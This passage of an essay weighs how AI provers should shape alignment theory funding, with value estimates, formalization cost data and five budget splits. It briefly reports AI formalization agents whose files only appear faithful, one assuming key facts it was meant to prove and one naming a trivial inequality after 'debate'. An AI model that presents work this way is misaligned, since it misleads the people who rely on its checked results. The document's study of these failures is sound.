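A theorem in pure mathematics matters largely because the community decides it does, but whether a toy model resembles a real AI doesn't depend on what alignment researchers decide. They can misjudge which questions are central for years, and changing how they award credit won't help if their judgement is wrong.

Being beaten to a result by a machine also has different consequences in alignment than in mathematics. A mathematics student who loses a thesis problem this way has lost part of a career, and mathematics may have lost some understanding that the student would have gained. If a machine settles an alignment question first, the student may be just as unhappy, but everyone who wanted safe AI is better off. Nguyen remarks that understanding is in some sense a luxury. That is less true in alignment, where people need to understand a theorem well enough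 to check whether its premises hold for their system, although they don't need to have found the proof themselves.

Alignment also differs from pure mathematics in where the effort would come from. A pure mathematician who does less theory-building probably does more proving, or leaves the field. Most alignment researchers instead run experiments, many of them on benchmarks that also draw effort toward what is easy to measure. If provers attract people from benchmark work, conceptual research loses nothing. The danger to conceptual research is greatest among the few theorists who now do both conceptual work and proofs.

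Provers may also bring new people into the field. One survey respondent was considering a move into AI safety, and many more mathematicians are now less sure of staying where they are. Suppose mathematicians add 5 units of effort, all of it on proofs, while the field's existing researchers keep 5 units on proofs and 5 on definitions. Under the square-root formula, progress rises from 15.8 to 22.4, close to the 23.7 that the best split of all 15 units would give. Under the minimum formula, progress stays at 5 until some of the newcomers work on definitions.

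## How should effort be divided, and what is worth preparing now?

Whoever pays these newcomers has to decide which questions they should work on. A rough way to compare questions is to multiply four estimates:

$$V = f \times s \times u \times W.$$

Here f is the chance that the formal statement is faithful, s is the chance that a prover then settles it, u is the chance that somebody uses the answer, and W is the value of that use. All four are guesses, but writing them down shows which one the decision depends on.

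### Two questions compared

The first question is a well-posed conjecture in complexity theory. Its statement is probably faithful (0.9) and a prover may well settle it (0.6), but its link to real AI systems is remote, so the chance of use is only 0.1. Its value is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054 of W. The second is a half-defined question about which preferences make an agent safe around a shutdown button. Its statement has only a 0.3 chance of being faithful, but developers would be more likely to use a good answer (0.4). If a prover has an even chance of settling it, its value is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06 of W. The table shows how these values change if one estimate rises to 1 and W is the same for both questions.

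| | Complexity conjecture | Agent question |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.054 | 0.06 |
| Perfect statement (f = 1) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Perfect prover (s = 1) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Certain use (u = 1) | 0.54 | 0.15 |

The choice depends mainly on how likely anyone is to use the conjecture. If that chance is 12% instead of 10%, the conjecture becomes the better question, and nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. Better provers help with both questions. The estimates for s are probably too high, since Zhang and colleagues cite a system that settled only 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. But setting s to 0.1 for both questions lowers the value of the conjecture to 0.009 and that of the agent question to 0.012, so the agent question is still slightly ahead.

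Work on definitions helps the agent question far more. If 60 days of this work raise f from 0.3 to 0.6, the question's value doubles from 0.06 to 0.12, a gain of 0.001 a day. A theorist who can write up another complexity conjecture in three days gains 0.018 a day. Work on definitions therefore becomes the better use of time when more than 18 similar questions share them.

An unfaithful statement can also do harm if people rely on its proof. With the original estimates, the probability of this for the agent question is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14, more than twice the chance of a useful answer. If relying on the wrong theorem does half as much harm as a useful answer does good, the expected loss is 0.07, which is more than the expected benefit, so the question isn't worth asking. After the work on definitions, the expected benefit is 0.12 and the expected loss is 0.04. Testing the statement on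 known cases first would reduce the loss further.

### What waiting would achieve anyway

Preparing a question is useful only if its answer wouldn't have arrived in time otherwise. If q is the chance that the answer would have arrived in time anyway, preparing is worth V(1 − q), before subtracting the effort involved. The complexity conjecture is already public, and anyone can give it to a prover in minutes, so its q might be 0.9, which makes preparing it worth 0.0054. Few people are working on the agent question's definitions, so its q might be 0.3, which makes preparing it worth 0.042. The two questions were almost tied before this adjustment, but preparing the agent question is now worth nearly eight times as much. If general models soon learn to write good definitions, its q will also rise to 0.9, and the two will be almost tied again.

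For proofs of known theorems, q is already very high. According to Xena, Kevin Buzzard had £1 million over five years to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and had promised only to reduce it to results from the 1980s. Anthropic's AI proved the whole theorem in 11 days. Buzzard had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Both are still worth doing, and he doubts that Anthropic will write the document.

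His experience suggests an order in which AI will replace the things that alignment theorists could prepare:

| Preparation | Cost in late 2026 | How soon AI replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written Lean proofs | Months or years of expert time | Already |
| Lean libraries of known theory | About $200 per textbook page in March, probably less now | Largely already, for standard material |
| Informal question bank | Days per question, once the definitions exist | Partly, since models can suggest questions but people still have to choose |
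| Agreed definitions | Months of several experienced theorists' time | Probably last, because colleagues have to accept them |

### How well AI formalizes a whole theory

The price per page comes from *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), in which agents formalized a 500-page graduate textbook in a week for around $100,000, or about $300 for each important theorem or definition. At that price, five textbooks on subjects such as game theory and learning theory would cost about 0.3% of Resolution's grant. Smaller projects cost much less. Anthropic reports that agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

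The results are less reliable in subjects that Mathlib doesn't cover. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026), agents fully proved only 84 of the 175 statements in a textbook on such a subject. An AI judge decided that 42% of the formal statements it assessed differed from the book, compared with 18% for the textbook that Gloeckle and colleagues had used. For example, one theorem covers matrices of every size, but its Lean version covers only sizes 1 to 7. The judge was a little too strict. Two of the researchers checked 20 of its verdicts and disagreed with two, both times because it had rejected a faithful statement.

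Building the missing library first seems to help a lot. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI formalize part of an optimization textbook, then used the resulting library to formalize 20 research papers. Human experts judged 473 of the 494 items (95.7%) faithful, though newer models and a separate checking agent probably contributed too. All 21 unfaithful items were in files that Lean accepted, and in at least one, the system had assumed key facts it was supposed to prove. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) sensibly tells agents to state a theorem faithfully and mark its missing proof with `sorry` rather than prove an unfaithful version.

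AI also makes mistakes in the basic definitions that other statements share. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 26 textbooks and formalized 71.3% of the target statements, including 84 of 118 in a book on the theory of computation. Some agents oversimplified the definition of a complicated object, such as a manifold, which spoiled many statements that depended on it. In an alignment library, "supervisor" would be that kind of object, and no textbook would give the correct definition. AI can also produce files that only appear to be about alignment. One author recently used AI to restate the field's open problems in Lean, and a reader found that a theorem with "debate" in its name was a trivial inequality between whole numbers. The author agreed that the name was misleading.

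People also have to decide what a statement is supposed to mean. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that asks a paper's authors whenever the intended reading is unclear. Five of the seven results in one paper needed repair, and the system had to make 94 readings explicit. It also raised four points that only the authors could settle, such as whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size. Those authors had finished their paper and knew what they had meant, but theorists with a half-defined question first have to agree on its meaning.

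Definitions also largely determine how much people have to read. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that finds which parts of a Lean project can affect the meaning of a chosen theorem. For one version of the prime number theorem, a person needs to check 1 of 309 items. In a cryptography project with many definitions, the tool ruled out only 27% of the items on average. An alignment library would probably be more like the cryptography project, so even a perfect prover would leave people with a lot to read.

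The low price is a reason to build libraries when a question needs them instead of years in advance. A library built for one purpose may not suit another. For example, Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that some of the AI's intermediate results cover only the special curves that the proof uses. An applied-modelling library listed on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, grows one paper at a time. It keeps reusable tools in one folder and each paper in its own folder, and it includes instructions for having a coding agent add the next paper. Alignment theorists could do the same and spend their own time on the shared definitions.

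### What preparation costs besides money

Running a prover is fairly cheap. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems it announced in August, although Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't reveal how many failed attempts it had paid for. At $2,000 an attempt, trying 100 questions costs $200,000, and if a tenth of the attempts succeed, each answer costs $20,000. Posing those 100 questions, however, would take one theorist years.

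Experienced theorists are therefore the scarcer resource. Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of people who can help found research teams already limits how much funders can spend on alignment, and that its own recruiting may worsen the shortage. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, which could leave them with fewer opportunities. Moving a theorist from a small group to a large one helps the field only if they achieve more there.

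One reason theorists might work in large organisations is access to unreleased models, because a large organisation can more easily afford the security that AI companies may demand. Anthropic offers outside mathematicians free or discounted subscriptions and research credits, which help with released models. However, concentrating theorists in a few places may make their ideas more alike. Resolution hopes to avoid this by giving its research directors a lot of autonomy.

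Preparation could also make AI more capable. Formal mathematics is training data for provers, and *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training a model only on mathematics can improve its reasoning in other subjects. But a bank of 1,000 alignment questions would add little to the formal mathematics that already exists.

The answers to those questions are a bigger concern because they can increase capabilities even if the formal statement misrepresents the alignment problem. For example, if a debate protocol gives models an incentive to be right on tasks that people can't check, companies can use it to make models better at those tasks. Similarly, an algorithm with lower regret is a better learner whatever its goal.

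Suppose a useful answer to the agent question would save alignment researchers 100 days. At a value of 0.06, the expected saving is 6 days. Suppose also that the proof would provide a learning algorithm, which companies would adopt with probability 0.4 whether or not the statement was faithful. The prover succeeds half the time, so the chance of adoption is 0.2. If adoption brings dangerous AI 30 days closer, the expected loss is 6 days, which cancels the saving. This risk is a reason to favour questions whose answers mainly help people judge AI systems, such as whether a training method can fail. For other questions, it makes sense to review the risk before publishing, as Resolution plans to do.

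### Five ways to divide a budget

People can agree on all this and still recommend very different budgets, because they disagree about the estimates. The following splits are only illustrations.

| Position | How it might divide $10 million | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Theory at scale | $4m definitions, $3m proofs and automation, $3m experiments | Large teams can get developers to use theory |
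| Small hedge | $0.5m question bank, the rest to existing programmes | Waiting would achieve most of the same results |
| Conceptual work first | $7m definitions, $1m proofs, $2m experiments | Most current statements aren't faithful |
| Experiments first | $8m experiments, $1.5m definitions, $0.5m proofs | Developers use experimental results much more often than theorems |
| Slowing AI first | $8m policy, $2m theory that could justify a pause | Alignment research won't finish in time |

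Resolution's argument for doing theory at scale is mostly about whether developers will use the results. It writes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies build their most advanced models, and it thinks that doing so takes more engineering than a small group can manage. It also expects theorists in one building to combine their ideas faster than separate groups that compare notes every six months. But the lack of influence so far is also some evidence that developers rarely need alignment theory. If no developer has changed a training method because of Resolution's work after two years, a funder should probably move most of the money to experiments. If several have, the funder should increase the budget.

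A small hedge makes more sense for someone who expects AI to write good definitions soon. Half a million dollars could pay two people to maintain a list of questions and run provers on it. They might not need to organise the proving themselves, because Prove2Me, the platform behind the AI's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, divides a project into "missions" that people and AI agents can work on in parallel (DAPLab, 2026). The main risk is that two people can't settle definitions for a whole field, so nobody uses their list. If other researchers start changing their plans because of the provers' answers, the hedge is too small.

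Those who want conceptual work first can point out that little of the effort behind alignment theory's best-known results went into the proofs. Agreement between independent groups would be a good reason to move money from definitions to proofs. For example, if two groups start from the same description of "honest answer" and reach equivalent definitions, a prover has a reliable definition to work with. If every group still has its own definition after several years, funding more definitions becomes hard to justify.

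Experiments have the best recent record, because AI agents have already found training methods that reduce known failures in small models. Favoring experiments also fits Carlsmith's plan to automate checkable research first. A funder would have less reason to favor them if methods that work on one generation of models keep failing on the next, or if people can no longer tell whether a stronger model's answers are good. Theory would then be worth more, since it can describe models that nobody can test yet. A surprising but repeatable experimental result would also justify some theoretical work, because it would give theorists something definite to explain.

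The case for slowing AI first is that all the other work needs enough time. If Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year held every year, a six-month project would have an 82% chance of finishing before superintelligence, and a two-year project 44%. If a slowdown reduced the annual chance to one in ten, those figures would rise to 95% and 81%. People who think good definitions take years therefore have an especially strong reason to want a slowdown. Funders should put more money into long theoretical projects if developers agree to slow down, and favour projects that can finish in months if negotiations fail and progress speeds up.

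A funder could test several of these assumptions with a trial of 20 questions, half of them well-posed and half only partly defined:

- To estimate f, two teams formalize each question separately and compare their definitions.
- To estimate s, the funder pays for a $2,000 prover run on each question, or $40,000 in total.
- To estimate u, researchers write down beforehand what they would do after each possible answer. If they would do the same thing whatever the answer, the question has little value.
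- To estimate q, a general model tries to pose the same questions from a description in ordinary language, and experts compare its versions with the teams' without knowing which are which.

At a success rate of one in ten, the trial would produce two answers on average but none 12% of the time, so it would measure s only roughly. The other results could still change a budget. If experts like the model's versions as much as the teams', the small hedge looks better. If the teams' definitions rarely match, the money should go to definitions before proofs. If hardly any researcher would act on the answers, most of the money should go to experiments. Researchers may exaggerate how readily they would change their plans, so the funder should check six months later whether anyone did.
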